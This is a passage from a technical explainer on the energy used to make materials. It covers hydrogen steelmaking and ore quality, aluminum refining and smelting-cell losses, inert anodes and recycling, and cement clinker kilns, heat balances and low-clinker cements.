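| Electrowinning and melting (assumed) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 480 |
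| Direct reduction with natural gas | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90 |

The three electric routes differ in energy use by less than the uncertainty in each figure, so energy use alone is not a reason to prefer one. Supplying the hydrogen plant with solar power would take 1.7 GW of panels, if they average a quarter of their rated output. Making all of today's blast furnace steel with hydrogen would take about 4,900 TWh a year, roughly a sixth of the world's electricity.

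**Ore quality.** Hydrogen, like natural gas, leaves the ore's other minerals in the iron. Pellets with 67% iron carry about 60 kg of these minerals per tonne of iron, and ore with 62% iron carries about 180 kg. The arc furnace must melt the extra 120 kg along with about as much lime, and the slag carries off iron oxide. Melting the extra material and replacing the lost iron would take another 0.3 to 0.4 MWh per tonne of steel. LKAB makes its pellets mostly from rich magnetite, which also gives off 0.7 GJ of heat per tonne of iron as it oxidizes during firing. Stegra and LKAB have agreed to test these pellets for Boden and to work towards a long-term supply contract, according to SteelOrbis' *LKAB and Stegra expand cooperation on iron ore pellet supply*.

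In a molten oxide cell, silica, alumina and lime are harder to reduce than iron oxide, so they stay in the bath. The cell can therefore use lower-grade ore in principle, but these oxides accumulate, and operators have to drain off part of the bath along with some iron oxide.

An electrolyzer that uses 1 kWh less per kilogram of hydrogen saves 54 kWh per tonne of iron. Solid oxide electrolyzers split steam instead of liquid water and can use about 40 kWh per kilogram if another process supplies the steam. This would cut the total by 0.5 MWh per tonne of iron, but these electrolyzers are less proven and tend to wear out sooner. Ordinary electrolyzers also lose efficiency with age, typically around 1% a year.

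Electrolyzers can run when solar power is available, but a shaft furnace works best at a steady rate, so a plant can store hydrogen to keep the furnace supplied. HYBRIT's test store is a steel-lined rock cavern of 100 cubic meters at up to 25 megapascals (250 times atmospheric pressure). It holds about 1.8 tonnes of hydrogen, enough to reduce 33 tonnes of iron. A plant that makes a million tonnes a year would need about 75 tonnes of hydrogen to run through 12 hours of darkness, or roughly 40 such caverns. According to Vattenfall's *HYBRIT*, storage can reduce the variable operating cost of making hydrogen by up to 40%. It does this by letting the plant buy electricity when it is cheap, but it does not reduce the amount of electricity needed to make the hydrogen.

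Running only on sunlight also takes more equipment. Electrolyzers that work a quarter of the time must be four times as large, about 1.2 GW instead of 310 MW for a million tonnes of steel a year. To cope with variable power, Vogl and colleagues also suggest stockpiling briquettes of reduced iron, and melting more scrap when electricity is scarce. Electrowinning cells can also vary their output, but a molten oxide cell needs nearly constant power because its current keeps it molten.

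Systemiq and the Energy Transitions Commission rate hydrogen steelmaking at 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, and direct electrolysis at 4 to 6. They think widespread commercial use of direct electrolysis is unlikely before the early to mid 2030s. Hydrogen steelmaking is ahead mainly because its shaft and arc furnaces are similar to those that gas-based steelworks have run for decades. A hydrogen plant can also start on natural gas and switch to hydrogen as electrolyzers and solar panels are installed, though the gas heater and some of the piping would need changing.

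## Aluminum from bauxite to metal

Smelters have made almost all new aluminum with electric current since the 1890s. A coal-fired furnace can't make aluminum the way it makes iron, because carbon removes the oxygen from aluminum oxide only above about 2,000 °C, where much of the metal turns into carbide or vapor. For each tonne of metal, electrolysis takes about 14 MWh of electricity and the other steps take about 21 GJ of fuel, most of it to purify the ore.

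### Refining the ore

Refineries have to remove iron and silicon oxides from the ore before smelting because these oxides lose their oxygen more easily than aluminum oxide does. Any that reach the smelting cell contaminate the aluminum with iron and silicon.

Bauxite, the main ore, is a mixture of aluminum hydroxides with iron oxide, silica and titanium oxide. Refineries treat it by the Bayer process, which the Austrian chemist Carl Josef Bayer developed in the 1880s. They grind the bauxite and heat it under pressure in a strong solution of sodium hydroxide, which dissolves the aluminum hydroxide:

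Al(OH)₃ + NaOH → NaAl(OH)₄

Some bauxites dissolve at about 145 °C. Others, including most Chinese ore, need about 250 °C. The iron oxide stays solid and settles out as red mud. Operators then cool the clear solution and stir in fine crystals of aluminum hydroxide, and over a day or two the reaction runs backwards and more hydroxide grows on the crystals. A kiln at about 1,000 °C drives the water out of them:

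2 Al(OH)₃ → Al₂O₃ + 3 H₂O

The product is alumina, a white powder of nearly pure aluminum oxide. The International Aluminium Institute's *Life Cycle Inventory Data and Environmental Metrics for the Primary Aluminium Industry* (2022) reports that making a tonne of alumina takes a world average of 2.7 tonnes of bauxite, including 10 to 20% water. The process leaves 1.2 tonnes of residue.

The kiln step needs at least 1.8 GJ per tonne of alumina, and good kilns use about 3 GJ. Most of the remaining energy makes steam. A cubic meter of solution yields only about 80 kg of alumina, so a refinery must heat some 12 cubic meters for each tonne. Heating that much from 60 to 145 °C takes about 5 GJ, and heating it to 250 °C takes more than 10 GJ. Heat exchangers recover most of this heat from the outgoing solution. The refinery also needs steam to boil off the water used to wash the mud and the crystals.

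The institute's average for refining, which counts all the energy used at the plant, fell from 14.3 GJ per tonne of alumina in 2010 to 10.7 GJ in 2019, when electricity supplied only about 5% of it. AlCircle's *Alumina refining fuel consumption hit 1 million TJ in 2024* reports the institute's 2024 totals as 1,188,250 terajoules and 138.59 million tonnes, which works out to 8.6 GJ per tonne. That is probably too low. The same calculation for 2019 gives 9.2 GJ, below the published 10.7, apparently because some refineries do not report their fuel. If the shortfall was similar in 2024, the true average was about 10 GJ.

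A mole of alumina weighs 101.96 grams and contains 53.96 grams of aluminum, so a tonne of metal needs at least 1.89 tonnes of alumina. Smelters use about 1.92 tonnes, because the powder contains some moisture and impurities and a little blows away. Refining therefore adds about 19 GJ to each tonne of aluminum.

### The smelting cell

Alumina melts at about 2,070 °C, which is too hot for a practical cell. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently developed the process that smelters still use, in which alumina dissolves in molten cryolite, a sodium aluminum fluoride, at about 960 °C.

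The cell is a shallow steel box lined with insulating brick and carbon. A pool of liquid aluminum covers the floor and serves as the cathode. The cryolite bath, with a few percent of alumina dissolved in it, floats on the metal. Carbon blocks hang into the bath from above and serve as anodes. Current flows down through the bath, aluminum collects in the pool, and the oxygen burns the anodes:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

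Feeders add alumina to the cell every minute or so, and workers siphon off metal about once a day. In theory, the reaction consumes 333 kg of carbon per tonne of aluminum. According to the International Aluminium Institute, smelters use 500 kg on average, partly because some of the carbon leaves as carbon monoxide. Workers also replace each anode before it burns away completely, and the stubs go back to the anode plant.

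Each aluminum atom takes up three electrons, so by Faraday's law a tonne of metal needs 2.98 million ampere-hours. Some of the metal dissolves back into the bath and reacts with carbon dioxide, and a good cell keeps about 94% of what the current makes. This fraction is the current efficiency, CE. With a cell voltage V, the electricity in MWh per tonne is

E = 2.98 × V / CE

At 4.1 volts and 94%:

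E = 2.98 × 4.1 / 0.94 = 13.0 MWh per tonne

The table divides the 4.1 volts among the parts of a typical modern cell.

| Where the voltage goes | Volts | MWh per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction at its minimum voltage | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Extra voltage to drive the reaction at a useful rate | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Resistance of the bath, including gas bubbles | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Resistance of the carbon anodes and cathode lining | 0.6 | 1.9 |
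| Metal conductors between cells | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 4.1 | 13.0 |

A cell's operating voltage hardly depends on its size, so smelters scale up cells by raising the current. A cell running at 500,000 amperes makes 3.8 tonnes of aluminum a day. A potline connects a few hundred cells in series, so the same current passes through each.

### Why the gap to the minimum is hard to close

Turning cold alumina and carbon into liquid aluminum and gas at 960 °C takes at least 6.3 MWh per tonne of metal. This is more than the 3.8 MWh in the table's first row because the cell must also heat the materials and supply the heat the reaction absorbs. A cell that uses 13.0 MWh per tonne is 49% efficient and loses the other 6.7 MWh as waste heat.

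The bath is the largest loss. The voltage across it is the current density times the distance between anode and metal, divided by the bath's conductivity:

0.8 A/cm² × 4 cm / 2.2 S/cm = 1.45 volts

Each millimeter taken off the gap between the anodes and the liquid metal would save about 0.1 MWh per tonne. But the strong magnetic fields around a potline make waves in the metal, and waves that come close to an anode speed up the reaction between metal and carbon dioxide. If lowering the anodes by 5 mm cuts the voltage to 3.92 V but also cuts the current efficiency from 94% to 90%, the cell still uses 13.0 MWh per tonne.

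Insulating the cell better is also difficult. Molten cryolite attacks almost every lining material that smelters can afford, so smelters keep the side walls cool enough for a crust of frozen bath to form and protect them. If the sides lost much less heat, the crust would melt and the bath would corrode the walls.

Running at lower current saves energy but requires more cells. Cutting the current by 10% would reduce the voltage lost to resistance by 0.23 volts and save about 0.7 MWh per tonne. The smelter would need 11% more cells for the same output, and each cell would give off about a fifth less heat, so its insulation would have to change.

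Progress is therefore slow. SunSirs' *Domestic Electrolytic Aluminum Production Remained Stable in the First Half of* (2025) reports that average DC electricity use per tonne in China fell by 0.4%, or about 50 kWh, in a year. It attributes the drop to better cells and graphitized cathodes, which conduct better than ordinary carbon linings.

### Averages for the world and China

The International Aluminium Institute's DC value for electricity use covers only the cells, and its AC value covers the whole smelter except casting and anode making. Fastmarkets' *China is the most efficient aluminium producer nation* (2016) gives the institute's 2015 averages as 12.88 MWh per tonne in China and 13.40 MWh worldwide. China was the only region below 13 MWh. An analyst quoted by Fastmarkets attributes China's lower average to the size of its new smelters, and large cells do lose less heat per tonne.

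Fastmarkets does not specify AC or DC, but its 2015 figures are almost certainly DC. In 2022 China introduced efficiency levels for AC electricity, with a benchmark of 13.0 MWh per tonne of liquid metal and a baseline of 13.35 MWh. According to S&P Global (2022), only 10% of Chinese capacity used less than the benchmark, and 20% used more than the baseline. An AC average of 12.88 MWh in 2015 would contradict this, because it would already have been below the benchmark.

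The Chinese AC average was probably about 13.3 MWh per tonne. A 350,000-tonne smelter in Inner Mongolia, described in Argus Media's *China to lift low carbon Al output in 2025*, was planned to use 4.65 billion kWh a year, which is also 13.3 MWh per tonne. The table's estimates for the rest of the world are based on the assumptions that China made 55% of the metal in 2015 and that AC values are 5% above DC. For 2024, they use the 59% Chinese share given in *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025).

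| | DC, 2015, MWh per tonne | AC, estimate for 2024, MWh per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Rest of the world | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| World | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The institute's electricity totals give a slightly lower result. Smelters used 848 TWh in 2019 to make 63.7 million tonnes, or 13.3 MWh per tonne. The institute's energy survey covered 98% of output, so the average could have been 13.6 MWh if the electricity total excludes the other 2%. A figure of 14 MWh is slightly high for the world average and too high for a new plant.

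### From mine to ingot

The next table adds the other steps. The figures for mining, anodes and casting are estimates from typical operating data.

| Step | Fuel, GJ per tonne of aluminum | Electricity, MWh per tonne of aluminum |
|---|---|---|
| Mining 5.2 tonnes of bauxite | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| Refining 1.92 tonnes of alumina | 18 | 0.3 |
| Making the anodes | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Smelting | | 13.9 |
| Casting | 1 | 0.1 |
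| Total | 21 | 14.4 |

Together these come to 73 GJ of delivered energy, close to the 70 GJ in the World Economic Forum's *Aluminium industry net-zero tracker* (2023). Neither total includes the carbon in the anodes as fuel. Burning that carbon, about 420 kg, would release 14 GJ, which raises the 73 GJ to 87 GJ. The earlier comparison between aluminum and copper wire also left the carbon out. When it is included, the half-tonne of aluminum that replaces a tonne of copper takes about 43 GJ, roughly the same as copper from 0.6% ore.

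Published figures for the fossil energy used to make aluminum vary far more than the energy that smelters receive. The International Aluminium Institute calculated 193 GJ of fossil fuel per tonne for metal made entirely in China, where coal supplied 80% of smelters' electricity in 2019, and 45 GJ for metal smelted with hydropower in Canada from South American alumina. Most of the difference comes from how the electricity is generated.

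### Why cells have to keep running

The current that makes the metal also keeps the cell hot. A 500,000-ampere cell gives off almost 1 MW of heat, and its bath is usually only about 10 °C above its freezing point. If only the metal and bath stored heat, a cell holding 25 tonnes of metal and 10 tonnes of bath would cool by 10 °C in less than ten minutes without power, and the bath could freeze solid in another hour and a half. Heat stored in the lining and the growing crust slow the cooling, and smelters usually expect to have three to five hours before they lose the cells.

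Solid bath barely conducts, so turning the power back on does not restart the cell. Workers have to break out the frozen bath and metal, and often replace the lining, which cracks as it cools. They then preheat the cells and restart them a few at a time. Because the cells are in series, a power failure stops a whole potline at once. If operators have warning, they can siphon off the metal and shut down in an orderly way, which saves many of the linings.

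Both kinds of shutdown happened in the Persian Gulf in 2026, during a conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Aluminum in December 2025* (2026) describes them. In early March, energy shortages forced the Qatalum smelter in Qatar to cut output to about 60% of its capacity of 648,000 tonnes a year. Aluminium Bahrain shut down three potlines, 19% of its capacity of 1.62 million tonnes a year, to save raw materials. On March 28 an attack damaged the Al Taweelah smelter in the United Arab Emirates and forced an emergency shutdown. Its owner estimated that full restoration could take up to 12 months, including time to repair the attack damage.

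Smelters also close when they cannot get long-term contracts for cheap power. The Mozal smelter in Mozambique stopped in March 2026 because its owners could not get a competitive long-term contract. A 263,000-tonne smelter at New Madrid, Missouri, stopped production in January 2024, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). American output per day was 11% lower in 2025 than in 2023.

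A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminum a year draws about 800 MW day and night, so running it on solar power would require 9.6 GWh from batteries or another source to cover 12 hours without sun. Adjustable heat exchangers on the cell walls can let a smelter raise or lower its power by roughly a quarter, which reduces the storage needed but does not eliminate it. This need for storage matters for industrial growth because solar farms use aluminum in panel frames, mounts and cables, and making that aluminum could take a noticeable share of the energy from a solar grid that is built quickly.

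### Inert anodes

An anode that does not burn would release oxygen instead of carbon dioxide:

2 Al₂O₃ → 4 Al + 3 O₂

An inert anode removes the smelter's need for petroleum coke, the oil-refinery residue used to make most anodes. But without carbon burning to help drive the reaction, the minimum voltage rises from 1.2 to 2.2 volts, and the minimum energy for making hot liquid metal rises from 6.3 to 9.3 MWh per tonne.

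Oxygen forms more easily on a good inert anode than carbon dioxide does on carbon, which might save 0.4 volts. Even with that saving, the cell in the earlier example would run at 4.7 volts and use 14.9 MWh per tonne, 15% more than before. To get back to 13.0 MWh, the gap between the electrodes would have to shrink from 4 cm to about 2.4 cm. That might be possible because an inert anode keeps its shape, so designers could hang anodes and cathodes side by side as vertical plates. Such a cell would give off only about half as much heat and would need much better insulation to keep the electrolyte molten.

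If the carbon is counted as energy, the inert cell at 4.7 volts uses less energy than the ordinary cell. The ordinary cell uses 47 GJ of electricity and 14 GJ of carbon, 61 GJ in all, while the inert cell uses 54 GJ, all of it electricity. An industrial base with no oil industry might accept the extra 7 GJ of electricity.

The main obstacle to inert anodes is the anode material. Hot cryolite dissolves most oxides, and oxygen at 960 °C attacks most metals. Whatever dissolves from the anode ends up in the aluminum, so even slow wear spoils the product. ELYSIS, a joint venture of Alcoa and Rio Tinto, and the Russian company Rusal have both made aluminum with inert anodes in test cells. Ordinary anodes last about four weeks, but an inert anode has to last far longer to repay its cost.

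*Different technology packages for aluminium smelters worldwide* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025) estimates that meeting net-zero targets would require refitting at least 18% of the world's smelting capacity with inert anodes by 2040 and 67% by 2050. At today's output, 18% is about 13 million tonnes of aluminum a year. These figures are calculated from a climate goal and are not evidence that the anodes will be ready.

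### Recycled metal

Heating aluminum to 750 °C and melting it takes 1.2 GJ per tonne. In practice, according to the World Economic Forum, recycling uses about 5% of the energy needed to make the metal from ore, or about 3.5 GJ per tonne. Hasanbeigi and Springer find that recycling emits 90 to 95% less carbon dioxide than production from ore.

Replacing the metal that burns in the furnace can take as much energy as the melting. Thin scrap such as shredded cans has a large surface area, so some of it turns back into oxide. If a furnace loses 5% of its metal this way, replacing the loss with metal from ore takes 3.7 GJ per tonne melted.

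Scrap supplied 37% of the world's aluminum in 2023. The International Aluminium Institute's *Global Aluminium Industry Greenhouse Gas Emissions Intensity Reduction Continues* gives total production that year as 111.2 million tonnes, and SMM's *Revived momentum in H2 2023 global primary aluminium production* (2024) gives 70.6 million tonnes from smelters, which leaves 40.6 million tonnes from scrap. Primary and recycled metal together take an average of about 48 GJ per tonne to produce, a third less than metal from ore.

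Much of the scrap in that average is factory trimmings, which were new metal a few weeks earlier. The U.S. Geological Survey counted 3.64 million tonnes of aluminum recovered from scrap in the United States in 2025, with 2.04 million from trimmings and 1.60 million from used products. If the same split held worldwide, used products would have supplied about 18 million tonnes in 2023, a fifth of the metal that did not come from trimmings.

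Because melting does not remove the silicon, iron and copper in mixed aluminum scrap, much of that scrap goes into castings such as engine blocks, which tolerate more silicon and copper than sheet does. Recyclers also dilute the impurities with new metal made from ore. In 2025, American secondary smelters, which melt scrap into alloy ingots, used 449,000 tonnes of this metal to make 1.39 million tonnes of alloy.

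## Cement and the clinker kiln

Making a tonne of cement takes far less energy than making a tonne of metal from ore, because the kiln only has to drive carbon dioxide out of limestone, not separate a metal from oxygen. Cement plants worldwide use an average of about 2.5 GJ of fuel and 0.1 MWh of electricity per tonne of cement. Nearly all the fuel goes into making clinker, the kiln-fired nodules that mills grind with other minerals to make cement. Making a tonne of clinker takes more energy than making a tonne of cement, and about eight times as much as making a tonne of concrete.

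### From quarry to cement

Cement plants make clinker from about four parts limestone to one part clay, with a little sand or iron ore to adjust the composition. They crush the rock and grind it to a fine powder called raw meal, while hot gas from the kiln dries it. A tonne of clinker takes about 1.55 tonnes of dry raw meal, and nearly all the difference leaves as carbon dioxide.

The raw meal drops through a tower of cyclones, steel vessels in which the powder mixes with rising kiln gas, picks up heat and separates out again. It leaves the tower at about 750 °C, according to the European Cement Research Academy's *Evaluation of the energy performance of cement kilns* (2017). It then enters the calciner, where burners keep the suspended powder at 850 °C or more and most of the limestone decomposes. The calciner burns up to 60% of the plant's fuel. Suspended powder takes up heat within seconds,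 much faster than a bed of material in a kiln, so adding a calciner lets a kiln of a given size make more clinker.

The rotary kiln is a sloping, brick-lined steel tube, often 5 meters across and about 80 meters long. The material tumbles down it for 20 to 30 minutes and reaches about 1,450 °C. The clinker then falls onto a grate, where fans blow cold air through it, and part of the heated air then feeds the flames. Finish mills grind the cooled clinker with a few percent of gypsum, which keeps the cement from setting as soon as it is mixed with water.

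Crushing and grinding take about three-quarters of the electricity used to make cement. According to the Confederation of Indian Industry's *Energy Benchmarking for Indian Cement Industry* (2025), the Indian plant that uses the least electricity per tonne of cement uses 49.9 kWh per tonne of clinker, of which the raw mill takes about 24 and the kiln's fans and drives take 19. Finish grinding takes another 22.3 kWh per tonne of cement. As Bond's law predicts, fine grinding takes far more electricity than the crusher, which uses under 2 kWh per tonne of limestone.

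### The heat of the reactions

The reaction that absorbs most of the heat is the decomposition of limestone:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Decomposing calcium carbonate into calcium oxide (lime) and carbon dioxide takes 178 kilojoules per mole, or 3.18 GJ per tonne of lime. Ordinary clinker is about 67% calcium oxide by mass, so making a tonne of it requires decomposing 1.20 tonnes of calcium carbonate, which takes 2.13 GJ and releases 0.53 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

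In the kiln, the lime combines with silica from the clay to form two calcium silicates, which later react with water and harden:

2 CaO + SiO₂ → Ca₂SiO₄

3 CaO + SiO₂ → Ca₃SiO₅

Both reactions release heat. For clinker with 60% Ca₃SiO₅, 20% Ca₂SiO₄ and the rest mostly compounds of lime with alumina and iron oxide, the balance is:

| Reaction | GJ per tonne of clinker |
|---|---|
| Decomposing the limestone | +2.13 |
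| Driving bound water out of the clay | +0.08 |
| Forming silicates and other clinker minerals | −0.46 |
| Net heat required | 1.75 |

The European Cement Research Academy gives a range of 1.59 to 1.84 GJ, depending on the raw materials, and uses 1.75 GJ as its default.

The silicate reactions release heat, but the kiln still has to reach 1,450 °C because Ca₃SiO₅, which gives cement most of its early strength, forms quickly only when part of the charge has melted. Ca₃SiO₅ slowly breaks down below about 1,250 °C, so the clinker has to cool fast. Heating a tonne of clinker to 1,450 °C takes about 1.5 GJ, but the cooler and the cyclones recover most of that heat.

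### Where the rest of the heat goes

The Confederation of Indian Industry publishes measured heat balances for eight kilns. The table shows one of them, converted from kilocalories, for a kiln with six cyclone stages that makes about 7,200 tonnes of clinker a day.

| Use or loss of heat | MJ per tonne of clinker |
|---|---|
| Clinker reactions | 1,717 |
| Gas leaving the cyclones | 469 |
| Surplus air from the cooler | 385 |
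| Kiln and cyclone walls | 176 |
| Heat left in the clinker | 109 |
| Total fuel | 2,856 |

The gas leaves this tower at 267 °C. Extra cyclones would cool it further, but each one would save less heat than the one before, because the rising gas, which includes carbon dioxide from the limestone, carries more heat than the powder can absorb. Each added cyclone would also increase the resistance the fans have to overcome.

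The cooler loses heat because it needs more air than the flames can use. In this plant, the fans blow 1.6 cubic meters of air through each kilogram of clinker, and 1.0 cubic meter of that air leaves through the vent.

When operators insulated the kiln walls better to save energy, the steel shell ran cooler, and alkali salts condensed behind the brick lining and damaged it. Operators also watch the temperature of the bare shell to find spots where the lining has failed.

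The record low for kiln fuel use is 2,805 MJ per tonne of clinker, at another Indian plant. However, the plant's listed heat uses and losses add up to 8% more than the heat from the fuel. Warm raw materials and air bring in some heat, but the European Cement Research Academy puts this at less than 5% of the total, so the true fuel use may be slightly higher than the record.

Drying the raw materials does not appear in the table because the exhaust gas supplies the heat. If the raw materials contain c percent water, the academy estimates the drying heat, in MJ per tonne of clinker, as

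E = 0.75 c² + 55 c + 50

Drying raw material that contains 6% water takes 407 MJ per tonne of clinker, which is most of the heat the exhaust gas carried away in the Indian example. At 12% water it takes 818 MJ, so a plant with wet limestone needs hotter exhaust gas and has to build fewer cyclone stages. This may be the only reason it burns more fuel than a neighboring plant. Over a year, modern kilns with six stages use 3,000 to 3,400 MJ per tonne of clinker, and those with three stages use 3,400 to 3,800.

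The oldest kilns take in raw material as a slurry and use up to 5,800 MJ per tonne of clinker, compared with 3,000 MJ for a modern kiln. If a third of the slurry is water, the kiln has to evaporate 0.8 tonnes of water per tonne of clinker, which takes about 2,800 MJ and accounts for the entire difference.

Size and steady operation matter less. A kiln that makes 1,500 tonnes a day uses up to 200 MJ more per tonne than one that makes 3,000. Stops and restarts add 160 to 320 MJ per tonne to the energy use measured in a short test of the same kiln. A new plant with fairly dry limestone is likely to use 3.1 to 3.3 GJ per tonne over a year.

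A boiler and turbine can turn some of the waste heat into electricity. The exhaust gas and cooler air in the example carry 854 MJ (237 kWh), which would yield 50 kWh of electricity at 21.3% efficiency, the highest in the Indian survey. The best plant generates 43 kWh per tonne of clinker, about as much as the most efficient plants use through the clinker stage. India's cement plants had 1,289 MW of this generating capacity in 2025, up from 240 MW in 2014.

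Carbon capture could use the same waste heat. The Global Cement and Concrete Association's *Cement & Concrete Industry Net Zero Action & Progress Report 2025/26* (2025) reports that the first commercial-scale cement plant with carbon capture became fully operational in 2025. The usual solvents need about 3.3 GJ of heat to release a tonne of captured carbon dioxide. A kiln emits about 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, including from fuel, so capturing all of it would take about 2.6 GJ per tonne of clinker and nearly double the plant's heat demand. The waste heat in the example could supply about a third of the heat needed for capture.

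### Measured averages

The industry's main database is GNR, which began as "Getting the Numbers Right" and which GCCA now runs. WBCSD's *Publication of the CSI GNR 2014 data*, from a business association that ran the database earlier, gives absolute values:

| | 1990 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiln fuel, MJ per tonne of clinker | 4,256 | 3,502 |
| Electricity, kWh per tonne of cement | 117 | 104 |
| Clinker share of cement | 83% | 74.5% |

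Kiln fuel use has hardly changed since. GCCA's *GNR 2.0* reports that energy efficiency in 2024 was 17% better than in 1990. If this refers to fuel per tonne of clinker, the 2024 average was about 3,530 MJ. GCCA had reported an 18% improvement for 2023, so the average may have risen slightly in 2024.

Systems Change Lab, which tracks the sector's carbon emissions, attributes the slower progress to equipment nearing its optimum efficiency. That explanation fits the newest kilns but not the average one, which burns about a quarter more fuel than the record-setting kiln in India. Kilns last for decades, and owners rarely replace them just to save fuel.

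Waste-derived fuels probably also raise average energy use, because they are often wet and produce more exhaust gas. Among the ten Indian plants that use the most alternative fuel, energy use rises from 2,930 MJ per tonne of clinker at those replacing 13% of their fossil fuel to 3,310 MJ at those replacing 38%, or about 15 MJ per percentage point. Modeling by the European Cement Research Academy suggests an increase of about 5 MJ per point, and Europe's average did not rise between 2000 and 2014 even though plants burned much more waste. Other differences between the Indian plants must therefore explain some of the larger increase there.

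The GNR average covers only about 21% of world clinker, according to CemNet's *An easy way to reduce thermal carbon emissions*, and includes little data from China, which makes half the world's cement. Hasanbeigi and Wang, in *Coal in Cement and Concrete*, cover China by multiplying estimated clinker output by typical kiln fuel use. They also arrive at about 3.5 GJ per tonne of clinker for a modern kiln, with most plants between 3.3 and 3.7.

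India's plants use less energy. The Confederation of Indian Industry gives averages of 3,100 MJ of heat per tonne of clinker and 73 kWh of electricity per tonne of cement, and the best plants reach 2,805 MJ and 56.1 kWh. Most of these data were self-reported in a questionnaire sent to over 100 plants, so the averages may be too low.

The best Indian plant uses only 56.1 kWh partly because its cement is just 63% clinker, so it mills and fires less raw material per tonne of cement. With 95% clinker, it would use about 72 kWh, still less than the 85 kWh that Hasanbeigi and Wang give as best practice.

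*Environmental Benchmarking for Sustainable Clinker Production* (Mend, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one Indian plant used 3,162 MJ of fuel and 52 kWh of electricity per tonne of clinker, averaged over several years. This is 6% less fuel and 29% less electricity than a benchmark from the literature, but slightly more of both than the Indian averages of 3,100 MJ and 50 kWh. The 52 kWh excludes finish grinding, so it is not comparable with figures per tonne of cement.

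Their carbon dioxide figures are less reliable. They attribute 738 kg of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker to limestone. That would require 940 kg of calcium oxide, but a tonne of clinker contains about 670 kg. They probably treated all the quarried limestone as pure calcium carbonate. The energy figures come from fuel and electricity records and do not depend on the limestone calculation.

GNR's list of indicators shows how easily published figures get mixed up. GCCA lists fuel per tonne of clinker both with and without the heat for drying fuels, and electricity per tonne of cement separately from electricity per tonne of clinker. It also separates purchased electricity from total use, which differ at plants that generate their own.

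### From clinker to cement to concrete

To convert from clinker to cement, multiply the kiln fuel by the clinker share. IRENA, the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives a world average share of 0.71:

0.71 × 3.5 = 2.5 GJ of fuel per tonne of cement

Electricity adds 100 kWh, or 0.36 GJ, bringing the delivered energy to 2.9 GJ. Counting the primary energy used to generate that electricity raises the total to about 3.5 GJ, a small increase compared with that for aluminum or scrap steel.

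Hasanbeigi and Wang give 2.8 GJ of fuel per tonne for typical cement, assuming a clinker share of 0.80, but their world total of 10,100 petajoules for 4.0 billion tonnes works out to 2.5 GJ per tonne. American cement has a clinker share of 0.88 and takes about 3.1 GJ of fuel per tonne at the same kiln efficiency as the typical cement. Part of the difference between American and typical cement disappears when the concrete is mixed, because American concrete makers often add fly ash or slag themselves.

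Concrete is mostly sand and gravel, which need only digging, crushing and washing. IRENA puts cement at 10 to 15% of concrete by volume. At 10%, a cubic meter contains about 320 kg of cement and weighs 2.4 tonnes, so cement makes up 13% of the mass. Heidelberg Materials' *Thermal energy efficiency* (2025) reports that the company's British sites used 10.5 kWh of fuel per tonne of sand, gravel and crushed stone in 2024, and 1.0 kWh per tonne of concrete for mixing. The table adds estimates for electricity of 5 kWh per tonne of sand, gravel and crushed stone, and 2 kWh per tonne of concrete for mixing.

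| Ingredient or step | Amount per tonne of concrete | MJ per tonne of concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 133 kg | 380 |
| Sand, gravel and stone | 790 kg | 45 |
| Mixing | | 10 |
| Total | | 435 |

Making a tonne of concrete takes about 0.43 GJ before delivery, compared with 18 GJ for a tonne of hot-rolled steel from an efficient blast furnace plant. Cement accounts for almost nine-tenths of the energy used to make the concrete. A high-strength mix with 20% cement would take about 0.6 GJ per tonne.

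Concrete takes a lot of energy in total because builders use so much of it. Making 3.8 billion tonnes of cement takes about 11 exajoules (billion GJ) a year, twice as much as smelting the world's new aluminum from ore, although a tonne of aluminum takes 25 times as much energy as a tonne of cement. IRENA puts the sector's energy use at about 12 exajoules, or 3% of the world's total.

The steel in reinforced concrete can take more energy to make than the concrete. A cubic meter of concrete takes about 1.0 GJ, and 100 kg of reinforcing bars in it add 1.8 GJ if the steel comes from ore or about 0.6 GJ if it comes from scrap. An energy estimate for foundations that counts only the concrete can therefore miss more than half of the total.

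Designs that use less material save energy. IRENA cites projects in Germany that cut material use by 25% without weakening the structure. For the same building, that saves more energy than replacing an average kiln with the best one.

### Cements with less clinker

Other minerals can replace much of the clinker. Blast furnace slag, fly ash from coal-fired power stations, and some volcanic rocks react with water and lime and harden much as clinker does. The table compares Indian cements, using the average Indian kiln and the best reported roller mill for each type. It includes about 0.4 GJ to dry each tonne of slag, and the calcined clay row is an estimate.

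| Cement | Clinker share | Fuel, GJ per tonne | Electricity, kWh per tonne | Total, GJ per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 3.0 | 70 | 3.2 |
| Fly ash | 66% | 2.0 | 52 | 2.2 |
| Slag | 35% | 1.3 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Calcined clay and limestone | 50% | 2.2 | 50 | 2.4 |

Slag is hard to grind, which offsets part of the energy saving. Grinding takes 31 kWh per tonne of slag cement, compared with 22 for ordinary cement and 19 for fly ash cement. Blended cements also gain strength more slowly, so builders may have to leave the molds on longer, especially in cold weather.

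The totals assign no production energy to slag and fly ash, just as steel figures assign none to scrap. The supply of both by-products depends on coal. A blast furnace makes roughly 300 kg of slag per tonne of iron, so world slag output could replace only about a tenth of the world's cement. Industry that made steel with hydrogen and ran on solar power would produce neither blast furnace slag nor fly ash.

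Clay and limestone have no such limit. Heating clay that contains kaolinite, a common clay mineral, to about 800 °C drives out its bound water and leaves it reactive:

Al₂Si₂O₅(OH)₄ → Al₂Si₂O₇ + 2 H₂O

A typical cement made with calcined clay is 50% clinker, 30% calcined clay, 15% raw limestone and 5% gypsum. Making a tonne of calcined clay takes about 0.9 GJ to heat the material, about 0.4 GJ to drive out the bound water and about 0.5 GJ to dry damp clay. With losses, a plant would need 2.0 to 2.5 GJ. The blended cement takes about a quarter less energy to make than ordinary cement and releases almost half as much carbon dioxide from limestone. Hasanbeigi and Wang call the technology mature and available now.

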